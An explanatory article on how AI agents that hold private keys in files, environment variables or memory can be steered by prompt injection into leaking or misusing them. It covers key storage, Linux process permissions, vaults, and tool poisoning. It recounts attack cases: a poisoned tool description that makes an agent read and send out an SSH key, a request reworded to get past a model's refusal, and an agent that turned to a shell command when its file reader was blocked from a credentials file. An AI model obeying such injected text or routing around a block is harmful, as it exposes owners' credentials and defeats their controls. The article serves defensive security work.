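# Why AI agents that hold private keys in software can be made to leak them by prompt injection

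## Private keys, AI agents and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that read files, run commands or call online services. Some tasks that people now give agents require a private key, the secret half of a cryptographic key pair, which its owner uses to sign data or prove an identity and never needs to share. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, by Sambrook and Sovio of Huawei (2026), lists signing code changes, certifying documents and vouching for software releases among these tasks. According to the paper, the keys are mostly kept in plain files, environment variables or ordinary memory. A key is software-resident if its raw value is in any of those places at any point during use.

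An AI agent that holds a private key often also reads text written by strangers, such as emails, web pages and bug reports, and it can often send data out. An attacker who controls some of that text may therefore be able to get the agent to disclose the key.

### Key pairs and signatures

A key pair consists of two mathematically linked values, a public key that the owner publishes and a private key that the owner keeps secret. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard for digital signatures, only a holder of the private key can generate a signature, but anyone can verify it with the public key. The signer usually uses a hash function to condense the message into a short digest, then signs the digest.

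A toy version of RSA, one of the algorithms in the standard, shows how signing and verification work. The public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. The message is 1204, and the toy hash function takes its last digit, 4, as the digest. The signer raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature, which is sent with the message. The verifier raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. This matches the digest, so the signature is valid. If someone changes the message to 1205 before it arrives, the digest becomes 5 but the signature still yields 4, so the check fails.

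Numbers this small provide no security, since anyone can factor 33 and work out the 7. Real RSA keys commonly have more than 600 digits, which makes that calculation impractical. But the arithmetic works the same for anyone, so whoever obtains the private key can produce signatures that no verifier can distinguish from the owner's. This is why NIST treats the security of the whole system as depending on keeping that key secret.

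### What private keys are used for

Git is the program that most software teams use to track changes to their code, and a commit is one recorded set of changes. The author's name and email on a commit are settings that anyone can edit. UCSB CS156's *github*, from a software course at the University of California, Santa Barbara, shows that a student could make a commit look like the work of Bill Gates. To address this, authors can sign a commit with a private key, and other people can check it with the matching public key, as Git's *Signing Your Work* explains. The code-hosting site GitHub marks a commit that passes the check as "Verified", and a project can refuse commits that lack a valid signature. That rule shut GitHub's own coding agent out of such projects until April 2026, when the agent began signing everything it commits, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*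 (2026). This is good evidence that agents now sign commits in routine work, but not that this agent can read the private key used to sign them.

Private keys also prove identity to other computers. SSH is the standard way to log in to a remote machine. *The Secure Shell (SSH) Authentication Protocol* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) defines a login method in which "possession of a private key serves as authentication". The user's machine uses the key to sign a block of data that includes the user name and an identifier for the current session. The server checks that it accepts the key for that user and that the signature is correct. The private key never crosses the network, and the session identifier stops anyone from replaying the signature in a different session.

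Cloud providers use a similar method for service accounts, which belong to programs instead of people. Google Cloud lets a customer create a key pair for a service account and stores only the public half. The program uses the private half to sign a short request that names the account and the permissions it is requesting. In Google's documented procedure, the program sends this signed request to a token server and receives an access token, which it can use to call other services.

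The third job is issuing certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular name, such as a website or an employee. The organisation that signs it, called a certificate authority, uses its own private key. Anyone who trusts the authority can accept a key they have never seen before. GitHub checks one type of commit signature, S/MIME, this way, using a public collection of trusted root certificates. An agent that administers a company's servers could hold the key of an internal certificate authority so that it can issue certificates to new machines without waiting for a person.

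### Private keys and bearer secrets

The access token at the end of Google's procedure is a bearer secret, not a private key. A bearer secret is a string that grants access to whoever presents it. API keys, which identify a paying customer to an online service, are also bearer secrets. "Credential" covers both private keys and bearer secrets.

SSH shows the difference because it supports both passwords and keys. The user's machine sends the password over an encrypted connection in a password login, but sends only a signature in a key login. A bearer secret such as a password therefore has to leave the machine every time the owner uses it, while a private key has no ordinary reason to leave. This gives defenders a small advantage, because a private key in outgoing traffic is almost always a sign of trouble, whereas an API key may be there for normal business.

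Many of the reported attacks on agents took bearer secrets, such as API keys, rather than private keys. They are still relevant to private keys because an agent that can open a file containing an API key can open a file containing a private key with the same tool and permissions. However, a model might not disclose both equally readily, so a leak rate measured for one can't be assumed for the other.

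*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi et al., 2026) warns that an attacker can reuse a long-lived bearer token outside the agent, user and session it came from. An attacker can do the same with a stolen private key and, if it is a signing key, can also sign statements that other people will attribute to the owner.

### The agent loop and prompt injection

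Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. A program surrounding the model sends it the request, the operator's standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model outputs a structured request to use one of the tools, such as to read a file. The program carries out that request, adds the file's contents to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which produces the next step. This repeats until the model outputs a final answer. The model's context is all the text it receives when it produces its next step.

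Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. An MCP server offers a list of tools, and the agent's software calls them with structured arguments. Sambrook and Sovio stress that the protocol defines the format of these calls but does not guarantee that the caller is allowed to make them. Whoever deploys the agent has to add a check for this.

Tool results enter the context alongside the developer's request, so a stranger's words can end up in the same text as the operator's instructions. Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of, or in addition to, those of the people it works for. The programmer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name that September, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, for a trick that Riley Goodside had just published. Goodside had asked GPT-3, an early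 language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence told the model to ignore the request and output a joke phrase, which it did.

Willison compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which a user types a database command into a form field and a poorly written program runs it. Programmers solved that problem by passing commands and data to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar separation in language models, but added in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their current architecture.

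In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system. This can threaten a key only when someone other than its owner can talk to the agent, as with a public chatbot. Indirect prompt injection arrives in content that the agent reads for its task, so the attacker needs no access to the system. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) introduced the concept and demonstrated it on real products. It showed, for instance, that text on a web page could influence Microsoft's Bing Chat even when the person viewing the page couldn't see it. It also described how a model with access to tools could use them to communicate back to the attacker, and it listed credentials among the data at risk. Moving secret data to where an attacker can read it is called exfiltration.

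### Stealing a key and misusing it

An attacker who can steer an agent can steal its key by getting the agent to hand over a copy, or misuse the key by getting the agent to sign something with it while the key stays where it is. This distinction predates AI agents. Many SSH users load their keys into a small helper program, also called an agent, which produces signatures on request. The IETF's *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol*, the internet standard for these helpers, sets the goal that an attacker who can reach the helper should not obtain a copy of the keys, but states that the attacker may still succeed in "stealing use of those keys".

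A stolen key works on the thief's own computer until the owner revokes it or the systems that accept it stop trusting it. The thief's use of it bypasses the agent's logs and any limits on the agent's activity, and the owner may not notice the theft because their own copy still works. An attacker who tricks the agent into using the key, without stealing it, needs continued access to the agent and must get it to comply again for each new signature. But even one success can have lasting effects. A forged certificate remains usable until it expires or someone revokes it, and an attacker who gets into a server once can often add their own key to the list the server accepts.

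What a thief gains depends on the job the key does:

- **A commit-signing key** lets the thief sign code in the owner's name. It does not by itself allow the thief to upload that code. However, GitHub's *About commit signature verification* tells users that they may register one SSH key for both login and signing, and a thief who takes such a key gets both powers. Revocation also comes too late for commits that GitHub has already verified, since these keep their mark even after the owner revokes the key.
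- **An authentication key** opens every system that accepts it, with whatever rights the account has, unless the system demands a second proof of identity. With a service-account key, the thief can keep requesting new access tokens as the old ones expire.
- **A certificate authority's key** is the most damaging to lose. The thief can issue certificates for any name that the authority may vouch for, and everyone who trusts the authority will accept them. Recovery means withdrawing trust from the authority on every machine that relies on it and replacing its legitimate certificates too.

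In computer science, a confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone not entitled to it. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy*, in which Norm Hardy described in 1988 a mishap at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code, with permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to proceed, which destroyed the billing records. Hardy explained that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", its user and its own permission, and had no way to state which one it was relying on.

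An AI agent with a private key is in much the same position, because it holds the operator's authority and takes instructions from text from mixed sources. Misuse of the key is a confused deputy problem throughout. Theft begins as one, because the agent uses its own right to read the key on behalf of someone who lacks that right, but once the thief has a copy, the agent is no longer needed. Hardware keystores, which sign internally and do not release the key, therefore block theft but not misuse. Sambrook and Sovio write that the attack moves from "read the key" to "convince the agent to invoke the key".

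Hardy's remedy was to have the user pass the compiler a reference that both identified a file and carried permission to write to it. The compiler received the file name in a known place, so a programmer could replace the name with such a reference. This remedy is harder to apply to an agent, because an injected instruction can appear anywhere in the text the agent reads.

A demonstration of prompt injection against a real product proves that the attack worked on one version at one time, but shows little about how often it would work. Controlled experiments measure an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, but only for the models and attacks the researchers chose. Field data on exposed credentials and real break-ins can show whether the danger exists outside the laboratory, but don't include undetected cases. The most direct way to test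 whether keys leak because the agent can read them is to move the key out of the agent's reach and repeat the attack. Some of this research comes from companies with a product to sell. Kenney and colleagues, for example, work for the company that makes the credential vault they tested.

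## What a process running as the agent can read

Linux determines whether a program may open a file mainly by checking which user account the program runs under. It does not check why the program is opening the file or whose text prompted the request. An AI agent running under a developer's account can therefore open the developer's private key files, even if no other user can. Keys in environment variables are almost as exposed. Keys in memory are harder to reach, and how much harder depends on the machine's settings.

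### User accounts and inherited access

A process is a running program, and each process has a user ID, a number that identifies an account. When one process starts another, the new process receives copies of the first one's user and group IDs, according to the Linux manual page *credentials(7)*. The kernel, the core of the operating system, uses these IDs to decide which files the new process may open.

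A coding agent that a developer starts from a terminal runs with the developer's user ID. When the model outputs a shell command, the agent's software runs it as a child process with the same ID, and any process the command starts inherits that ID too. The exceptions are a few programs, such as sudo, that switch to another account when they run.

Every file has an owner and separate permissions for the owner, a group and everyone else. Normally, only the owner can read a private key file. This protects the key from other people who use the machine, but not from programs the owner runs, including the agent.

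A tool that an agent starts on its own machine under its own account has the same read access as the agent. Sambrook and Sovio state this as a general rule for every tool an agent can call, but it does not hold for an MCP server on another company's computer, which runs under an account there and cannot open the developer's files.

A local tool may also have more access than the model can use. The process running a weather tool that accepts only a city name could open the developer's key file, but the model can't make it do so if the tool works as described. Coding agents normally have one tool that opens any file by name and another that runs any shell command, either of which gives the model access to everything the account can reach.

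### Key files

The program that creates SSH keys, ssh-keygen, normally saves them in a hidden folder in the user's home folder, under standard names listed in OpenBSD's *ssh-keygen* manual. An attacker can therefore probably guess which files an injected instruction should tell the agent to read. OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, ignores a private key file that other accounts can read, so these files are usually readable only by their owner's account. A tool running under that account can still read them.

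A .env file is a plain text file of names and values, usually in a project's main folder, which a program loads when it starts. Developers use it to keep API keys, database passwords and sometimes private keys out of their source code. A coding agent works in the same folder, so it may open the file during an ordinary task, such as finding out why a program can't connect to its database. The credentials then enter the model's context before any attacker has asked for them. Nothing enforces strict permissions on a .env file, and on many systems other accounts can read a new one.

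Cloud credentials are often in files as well. A Google service-account key usually comes as a file that contains the account name and the private key as text. Programs commonly find this file through an environment variable that holds its path, so anyone who reads the variable learns where the key is. If a person logs in with Google's command-line tool instead, the saved file contains a long-lived token that anyone who has it can use. A tool that runs under the same user account can read either file.

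Many agents run in a container, a group of processes to which the kernel gives its own view of the file system and network. Docker is a common program for running containers, and Kubernetes manages them across many machines. Both can deliver a secret as a file inside the container. Kubernetes keeps these files in memory rather than on the machine's disk, and by default it lets every account in the container read them. This method keeps the secret away from other containers and out of the container image, the template for starting copies of the container. But an agent running in the container that receives the secret can read it like any other file.

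### Environment variables

An environment variable is a named piece of text that a program receives when it starts. A child process inherits a copy of its parent's environment, as the Linux man-pages' *environ(7)* explains. If an operator puts a private key in a variable and then starts an agent, the agent's process has a copy, and so does every command the agent runs, unless the agent's software removes the variable first. Any of those commands can print the key, and some programs may do so by accident because they write their whole environment into error reports.

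A process running as the agent may also be able to read the environments of processes that the agent did not start. On Linux, the /proc folder has a subfolder for each running process, containing a file that shows the environment with which the process started. Later changes do not appear in that file, according to the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* (2026). A program that loads a .env file after starting therefore doesn't expose those values through /proc, although the .env file itself may still be readable. A program that deletes a key from its environment after use may leave the original copy visible in /proc.

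A process that wants to read another's starting environment must pass a permission check. The Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)* sets out its steps:

1. The reader's user and group IDs must match those of the target process.
2. The target must be "dumpable". Ordinary programs are, but a program can switch this flag off to keep other processes out.
3. The reader must have every special kernel privilege that the target has.

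A process with the debugging privilege, which administrators normally have, is exempt from all three conditions. Security modules can impose further limits. Most programs run by the same person meet the conditions with respect to each other, so a tool that an agent starts can usually read the starting environments of that person's other programs. One demonstrated attack targeted an agent on a build server, a machine that automatically tests and publishes code, and read another process's environment.

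Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tested whether four open-source agents that run on a user's own machine would disclose secrets from files and environment variables. The best known of the four is OpenClaw, which gives a model access to the user's shell, files and messaging accounts. In one test, the researchers put a secret in an environment variable and sent the agent a message asking it to print all its environment variables. In the other, they put a secret in a file in the user's home folder and asked the agent for it. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

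OpenClaw, which by default has no sandbox to limit what a process can reach, disclosed both secrets. The other three agents, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, disclosed neither. Each ran with some form of sandbox, although the researchers had to switch Nanobot's on. All four agents used the same model, so the difference most likely came from the software around it.

The results also depended on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenClaw disclosed the secret in the environment but not the one in the file. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it disclosed only the one in the file, and with GPT-5.5 it disclosed neither. The researchers did not adapt their wording to these models, so a more persistent attacker might have done better. IronClaw withstood both attacks with every model. An agent's permissions thus limit what it can disclose, and the model affects whether it discloses what those permissions let it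 read. The tests used made-up secrets instead of private keys, and the requests came directly from someone messaging the agent, so the results do not show how often indirect prompt injection would succeed.

### Memory

A program that signs data in software needs the private key in its memory while it does the calculation, even if the key was never in a file or an environment variable.

The /proc folder also makes each process's memory available as a file, but access to it requires a stricter version of the permission check, according to the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_mem(5)*. The difference matters on machines that use Yama, an optional security module in the kernel. The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* describes the weakness it addresses: a user's processes can examine the memory of that user's other processes. An attacker who takes over a chat program could go on to extract credentials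 from the same person's browser or SSH sessions. Yama has four settings:

| Setting | Who can read another process's memory |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any process of the same user, if the target is dumpable |
| 1 (default) | Only a process that started the target, directly or through other processes, or one that the target has named |
| 2 | Only a process with the debugging privilege |
| 3 | No process, and nobody can relax the setting while the system is running |

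A process with the debugging privilege can also read memory under settings 0 and 1.

Under the default setting, a command that an agent runs cannot read the memory of the developer's browser, a signing program in another terminal, or the agent's own process, because the command did not start any of them.

Sambrook and Sovio write that keys in files, environment variables and container memory are accessible to any process the agent can reach. This claim is accurate for files that the account may open. It is nearly accurate for the environment variables a process started with, because Yama restricts only the stricter check and doesn't make those variables any harder to read. The claim is too strong for memory.

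Several common setups weaken the protection of memory, however. Some Linux systems lack Yama or use setting 0. An agent that can use sudo without a password can give itself the debugging privilege. Programs can also build sandboxes with user namespaces, which give a group of processes its own set of user IDs. According to the Linux man-pages, a program that isolates itself this way effectively loses Yama's protection, because the same user's processes outside the sandbox gain full privileges over those inside.

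Code that runs inside the process holding the key needs no permission to read it, because the kernel always lets a process read its own memory. A plug-in that the agent's software loads into its own process can therefore read any key the software has in memory, while a tool that runs as a separate process may not be able to.

A memory dump is a copy of everything that one or more processes have in memory at a given moment. Sambrook and Sovio point out that a dump of a container recovers any key its processes are holding. An ordinary process inside the container can't dump the whole container. That normally takes an administrator of the host (the machine that runs the container) or someone who controls the container software. But some operators give an agent access to Docker's control socket so that it can build and start containers, which amounts to administrator access to the host.

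A dump may contain gigabytes of unlabelled data, but an attacker can use the public key to find an RSA private key in it. In the toy example above, the public key was the pair 33 and 3, and the private key was 7. The first number, 33, is the product of the primes 11 and 3, and programs usually keep both primes in memory because they make signing faster. The attacker tests which numbers in the dump divide 33, finds 11, and divides 33 by 11 to get the other prime, 3. The attacker then subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results to get 10 × 2 = 20. The private key is the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by the second public number, 3, and divided by 20. That number is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21. The same test works on real keys, whose primes have hundreds of digits.

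### Three tiers of key handling

Sambrook and Sovio write that credential handling for MCP agents has developed through three tiers. In the first, the key is stored in plain text in an environment variable or configuration file, where any tool the agent runs can read it.

The second tier uses a software vault, such as HashiCorp Vault or Keeper Secrets Manager, which stores keys centrally and releases them to authorized programs. The keys no longer sit in a plain file. But when a program such as an MCP server requests a key, the raw value enters the memory of the server's container, where a memory dump recovers it.

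In the third tier, a separate system delivers the key to an isolated container at run time and never writes it to disk. Kernel features restrict the container further. Landlock can limit which files a process may open, and seccomp limits which requests it may make to the kernel. The key still enters memory, where a sufficiently privileged process can read it.

Sambrook and Sovio conclude that no software-only design can eliminate the exposure, because the raw key reaches memory in all three tiers. The premise is correct, but the tiers differ greatly in what an attacker needs. In the first, a single injected instruction to read a file may be enough. In the third, the attacker also needs privileged access to memory, which prompt injection doesn't provide by itself. An attacker with that access has almost as much control over the host as one who has compromised the kernel, a case Sambrook and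 Sovio exclude from their threat model.

How much a vault helps depends on where it delivers the key. If a startup script fetches the key and puts it in the agent's environment, the key is as exposed as in the first tier. If the vault delivers it to an MCP server that runs under a different account, the agent's tools can't read it directly. Some vaults can also sign data on request without releasing the key. The raw key is then only in the vault's memory, so an attacker who steers the agent can misuse the key by requesting signatures but would have to break into the vault to steal it.

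### What common protections change

**Passphrases.** ssh-keygen asks for a passphrase when it creates a key, but accepts an empty one. If the user sets a passphrase, the program encrypts the private part of the file with it, according to Rivoreo's *ssh-keygen*, an old copy of the OpenSSH manual. An agent that leaks this file gives the attacker only an encrypted key. The attacker can then guess passphrases on their own computer for as long as they like, so a weak one may only delay the theft.

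An unattended agent has nobody to type the passphrase that decrypts its private key, so its operator may leave the passphrase empty or store it where the agent's software can find it. In the second case, injected text can direct the agent to both the encrypted key and the passphrase.

**ssh-agent** is OpenSSH's version of the SSH helper program described earlier. A person types the passphrase once, when OpenBSD's *ssh-add* loads the key, and ssh-agent keeps the usable key in memory. Programs that connect to it receive only signatures and other results, never the key, according to Android's copy of the *ssh-agent* manual. The Linux kernel documentation cites ssh-agent as a program that blocks other processes from attaching to it by changing its dumpable flag. A tool running under the same account therefore can't take the key from ssh-agent's memory without special privileges.

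The tool can still ask ssh-agent for signatures. Programs connect to ssh-agent through a socket, a special file that lets processes exchange messages, and find the socket through an environment variable. An AI agent started from the same terminal session normally inherits that variable, as do its tools. OpenBSD's *ssh-agent(1)* warns that although the socket is closed to other ordinary accounts, an administrator or another process running as the same user can easily abuse it.

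By default, a loaded key has no time limit. A user can set one, or require confirmation each time a program uses the key. Confirmation is an obstacle to misuse if the user checks what they are approving, but a developer whose AI agent makes dozens of commits a day may well stop checking.

Loading a key into ssh-agent does not delete the key file. If the file has no passphrase, a tool can read the key from it without using ssh-agent.

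SSH can forward the connection to ssh-agent, so programs on a remote server can use keys loaded on the user's laptop. An AI agent on that server could then log in elsewhere with a key that was never on the server. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) describe a credential broker, a separate program that holds the credential and acts for the agent. They decided against forwarding in their design because they considered misuse of a forwarded connection hard to limit.

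**Encryption at rest.** Disk encryption protects a key if someone steals the disk or a machine that is switched off. While the machine is running, the operating system decrypts each file for any process that has permission to open it, including the agent's tools. Jin and colleagues argue that agents are most vulnerable while using a secret, when encryption at rest does not protect it.

**Separate user accounts.** An operator can run the AI agent under its own account. Its tools then have a different user ID from the developer, so the kernel stops them from reading the developer's owner-only key files and the memory and initial environment variables of the developer's processes. This is probably the most effective of the four measures for keys that the agent doesn't need. It fails if the agent can use sudo to become an administrator, and it doesn't protect files that every account can read,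 as .env files often are.

Running the agent under a separate account does not protect the keys it uses if that account can read the files or variables that hold them. To protect those keys, the operator has to put them and the program that signs with them under another account, and let the agent only send requests to that program. Credential brokers work this way.

### A constructed example

The following example is invented, but each part of it is a plausible way to set up a machine. A small company has an agent that maintains its code and servers. The agent runs on one Linux machine under an account called ops, and its tools can read files and run shell commands. Yama is at its default setting. The company gives the agent three keys to work with:

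- The **commit-signing key** is in a file in the home folder of ops, encrypted with a strong passphrase. An engineer loads it into ssh-agent whenever the machine restarts and does not require confirmation for each use.
- The **service-account key** gives access to the company's cloud storage. A startup script places its full text in the agent's environment.
- The **certificate authority's key** is in a software vault. A separate certificate program, which also runs as ops, has an access token for the vault in its starting environment. It uses the token to fetch the key and then keeps the key only in memory.

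Suppose an attacker plants instructions in a bug report and the agent follows them. The service-account key is the easiest to steal, because a command that prints the agent's environment will output the complete private key.

The commit-signing key is safer. The key file is encrypted, and the kernel stops the agent's tools from reading ssh-agent's memory. But ssh-agent will sign whatever the tools submit, so the attacker can get commits signed for as long as they can steer the agent.

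An attacker may be able to steal the certificate authority's key, the company's most valuable private key, even though it looks like the best protected of the three. The agent's tools did not start the certificate program, so Yama prevents them from reading its memory, which holds the key. But the tools and the program both run as ops, and Yama does not restrict access to a process's starting environment. A tool can read the program's access token there and present it to the vault. The token is a bearer secret, so the vault releases the key to whoever presents it, unless the vault has a further check, such as accepting the token only once.

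The table sets out these cases, together with three others that the company could easily have created.

| Storage place | Who can read it | Conditions | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key file without a passphrase | Any process running as the owner, and administrators | None beyond the file's permissions | The complete private key |
| Key file with a passphrase (commit-signing key) | The same processes | None beyond the file's permissions | An encrypted key, usable only with the passphrase |
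| ssh-agent (commit-signing key) | Processes of the same user can request signatures but can't read the key | The key is loaded and does not require confirmation | Signatures |
| Secret file in a container | Processes in the container that receives it | The file's permissions, which are often open to every account in the container | The complete private key |
| The agent's own environment (service-account key) | The agent and the commands it starts | The agent's software has not removed the variable | The complete private key |
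| Another process's starting environment (vault token) | Other processes of the same user | The target is dumpable and has no extra privileges | The token, and through it the certificate authority's key |
| Another process's memory (certificate authority's key) | Under Yama's default setting, mainly the processes that started the target | The target is dumpable, or the reader has the debugging privilege | The complete private key |
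| Memory dump of a whole container | Administrators of the host and anyone who controls the container software | The key is in memory at the time of the dump | Every key that the container's processes are holding |

The company could fix the worst problem by running the certificate program under its own account. The agent's tools would then fail the user ID check for the program's memory and starting environment, so they could not read the vault token. The agent could still request certificates, so an attacker who steered it could obtain one for any name the certificate program accepts.

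## How injected text leads to disclosure

The invented company leaks its service-account key only if its agent follows the instructions planted in the bug report. Suppose the attacker files a report about a failed upload to cloud storage and asks whoever investigates to include the machine's environment settings in a reply. When the agent fetches the report, the attacker's text enters its context. The model treats the request as part of the job and uses the shell tool to print the environment, which contains the complete key. The model then posts the output as a public comment, and the attacker copies the key from the page.

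The theft needs every one of these steps, so the company can prevent it by breaking any of them.

| Step | What must hold | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text enters the context | The attacker can write something the agent will read, or control the description of one of its tools | Giving the agent only text and tools from trusted people |
| The model treats the text as an instruction | The model neither ignores nor refuses it | Training and filters make this less likely but can't rule it out |
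| A tool reads the key | The tool runs under an account that can read the key | Keeping the key under another account or in a hardware keystore |
| An action sends the key out | The agent can put data somewhere the attacker can read | Closing every outbound channel |

File permissions and network rules give the same answer every time, whatever the attacker writes. The model's behaviour is less predictable.

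### Why the model may obey a stranger

A language model receives its context as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text converted to numbers. The operator's standing instructions, the developer's request and the stranger's bug report all go into the same sequence. The agent's software usually puts markers between them, and model developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. But the markers are tokens too, and the model computes each new token from everything before it, so words in the bug report can determine the next tool call.

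Databases can keep data separate from instructions, which is how programmers solved SQL injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads people to expect a similar cure. He writes that a model doesn't distinguish data from instructions and has only a "next token", so developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. Detecting attacks, marking external text as data and training models to put real instructions first all add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

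David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, such as Tymshare's compiler, but he thinks they can only reduce the risk with a language model. He recommends safeguards that limit what the system can do even when an injection succeeds. He adds that the task may not suit a language model if an organisation can't accept the remaining risk.

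OpenAI reached a similar conclusion that month about its AI browser, ChatGPT Atlas, saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). In May 2026, Australia's national cyber security agency, ASD's ACSC, and five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would almost certainly exclude issuing certificates for a whole company.

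More recent results are better than these statements might suggest. Anthropic commissioned a test of its coding agent, Claude Code, in a mode where software decides which actions to allow. Willison reported in August 2026 that none of the 720 injection attempts succeeded, though he wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described an attack on the same mode by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who put its success rate at 80%. The earlier test therefore does not show that the defence would stop an attacker looking for a new attack, even though it stopped all 720 attempts.

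Even a very low success rate may be too high for a private key, because one success is enough to steal it. Anthropic reports that single attempts against its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeed roughly 0.1% of the time on a prompt injection benchmark. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them at that rate would have a 63% chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.999^1000 is about 0.63. Real attempts are not independent. Repeating a text that the model reliably ignores achieves nothing, while an attacker who learns from failures can do better. The attacker can also try the same text on many companies' agents. Defenders who watch for failed attempts, as David C recommends, get some warning.

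Attackers can also get past filters that look for suspicious phrases by rewording the request. In one attack that Willison recounts, researchers wanted an agent to find a login token. They gave the token an innocent name and described its first characters, because models often refuse a plain request to steal credentials.

### Content and tool descriptions

The bug report is an example of indirect prompt injection. Shared documents and comments in source code can also carry injected text, which the attacker may hide from people in tiny or white lettering that software can still extract. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey of 128 papers, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) class indirect injection as an attack by an outsider who can't interact with the agent directly. The outsider has to place the text where the agent will find it, which is easy when the agent's job is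 to read whatever strangers submit.

Sometimes the user enters the injected text. In an exercise at Anthropic, a phishing message led an employee to instruct Claude Code to send out cloud credentials, and it did so in 24 of 25 attempts, according to InfoQ (2026). The instruction was even harder to recognize as malicious here because it came from the user.

Injected text can also reach the agent through the descriptions of its tools, which are part of its context. An MCP server supplies the descriptions of its own tools, so an attacker who controls the server can add instructions to them, an attack known as tool poisoning. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term with the example of a tool that supposedly added two numbers. Its description contained instructions for the model to read the user's SSH private key and pass the contents in an extra text field.

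The company, which sells agent security products, tried this on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The agent read the key file and sent it to the malicious server in the request to add the numbers, so the poisoned tool provided both the hostile text and the channel through which the key leaked. Cursor asked the user to approve the request, but the approval window did not show the key.

An agent can reasonably regard any instruction in a web page as out of place, but a tool description is supposed to contain instructions, so the agent has to decide whether each one goes beyond explaining the tool. A poisoned description can also affect tools from other servers. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email tool and a malicious tool for adding numbers. The malicious tool's description claimed that all email had to go to a certain address for technical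 reasons. The agent then sent the user's emails there, even though the user had named a different recipient and the task did not involve adding numbers.

Reviewing a tool before installing it offers limited protection if its provider can change the description later. Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of a finance department whose agent uses an outside service to check suppliers' bank details. An update to the service adds hidden instructions to the tool's description but leaves its name and visible summary unchanged. The next time an analyst asks about a supplier, the agent collects 30 unpaid invoices and attaches a summary of them to its request to the service. The analyst sees a normal answer, and the agent has used only approved tools with valid permissions. Microsoft recommends reviewing changes to tool descriptions as carefully as changes to the agent's standing instructions.

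Cursor's approval process had a related flaw, known as MCPoison (CVE-2025-54136). A project can include a file that lists MCP servers and the command that starts each one. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor asked the user to approve each entry once and afterwards checked only the entry's name. An attacker could add a harmless command to a shared project, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace it with a malicious one. Each time the colleague opened the project, Cursor would run the new command without asking.

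The attacker needed permission to change the shared project or files on the victim's machine, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), the official record of the flaw. Version 1.3, released in July 2025, requires approval again after any change. MCPoison replaced a command rather than a description, so the attacker didn't have to persuade a model. As with tool poisoning, the user got something other than what they had approved.

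### Through the model's context or around it

In the bug report example, the shell tool returns the key as text into the model's context, and the model then copies it into the comment it posts. Software can therefore replace anything that looks like a key before the text reaches the model, and check the model's output for keys before carrying out the next action. Private keys are fairly easy to recognise because most key files start with a standard line that identifies them.

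A key that enters the context can also spread without an attacker's help. Kenney and colleagues say copies may end up in places such as conversation histories, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. If the model runs on another company's servers, the key goes there too. If the agent opened a credentials file earlier in the task, an attacker only has to get the model to repeat what is already in its context.

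A model can send a key without seeing it. A single shell command can read a file and transmit its contents. The model writes the command, which contains the file's location and a destination, and gets back only a message that the command succeeded. The key never enters the model's context, so software that checks only the context can't remove it. A check on outgoing traffic may also miss the key if the command encodes or encrypts it first.

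The instructions an agent follows may not reveal that any data will be sent. Willison describes a hypothetical software package whose instructions tell developers to run a helper program before the tests. The helper supposedly fetches some files, but it actually sends out a copy of all the data it can reach. The agent only has to run this one plausible command for the data to leak.

Redaction prevents some accidental leaks and simpler attacks, but it doesn't protect a key that the agent's tools can still read. Blocking one tool may not help either. Willison recounts that Google's coding tool Antigravity blocked its normal file reader from opening a protected credentials file, and its model then tried a shell command instead. A permission enforced by the operating system would have applied to both the file reader and the shell command.

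### Outbound channels

An agent that can only read web pages can still send data by putting it in the address of a page it requests from the attacker's server. The server records the address when the request arrives. The agent can also put the data in the address of an image or link in its reply. The server then receives the data if the user's app loads the image automatically or if the user clicks the link.

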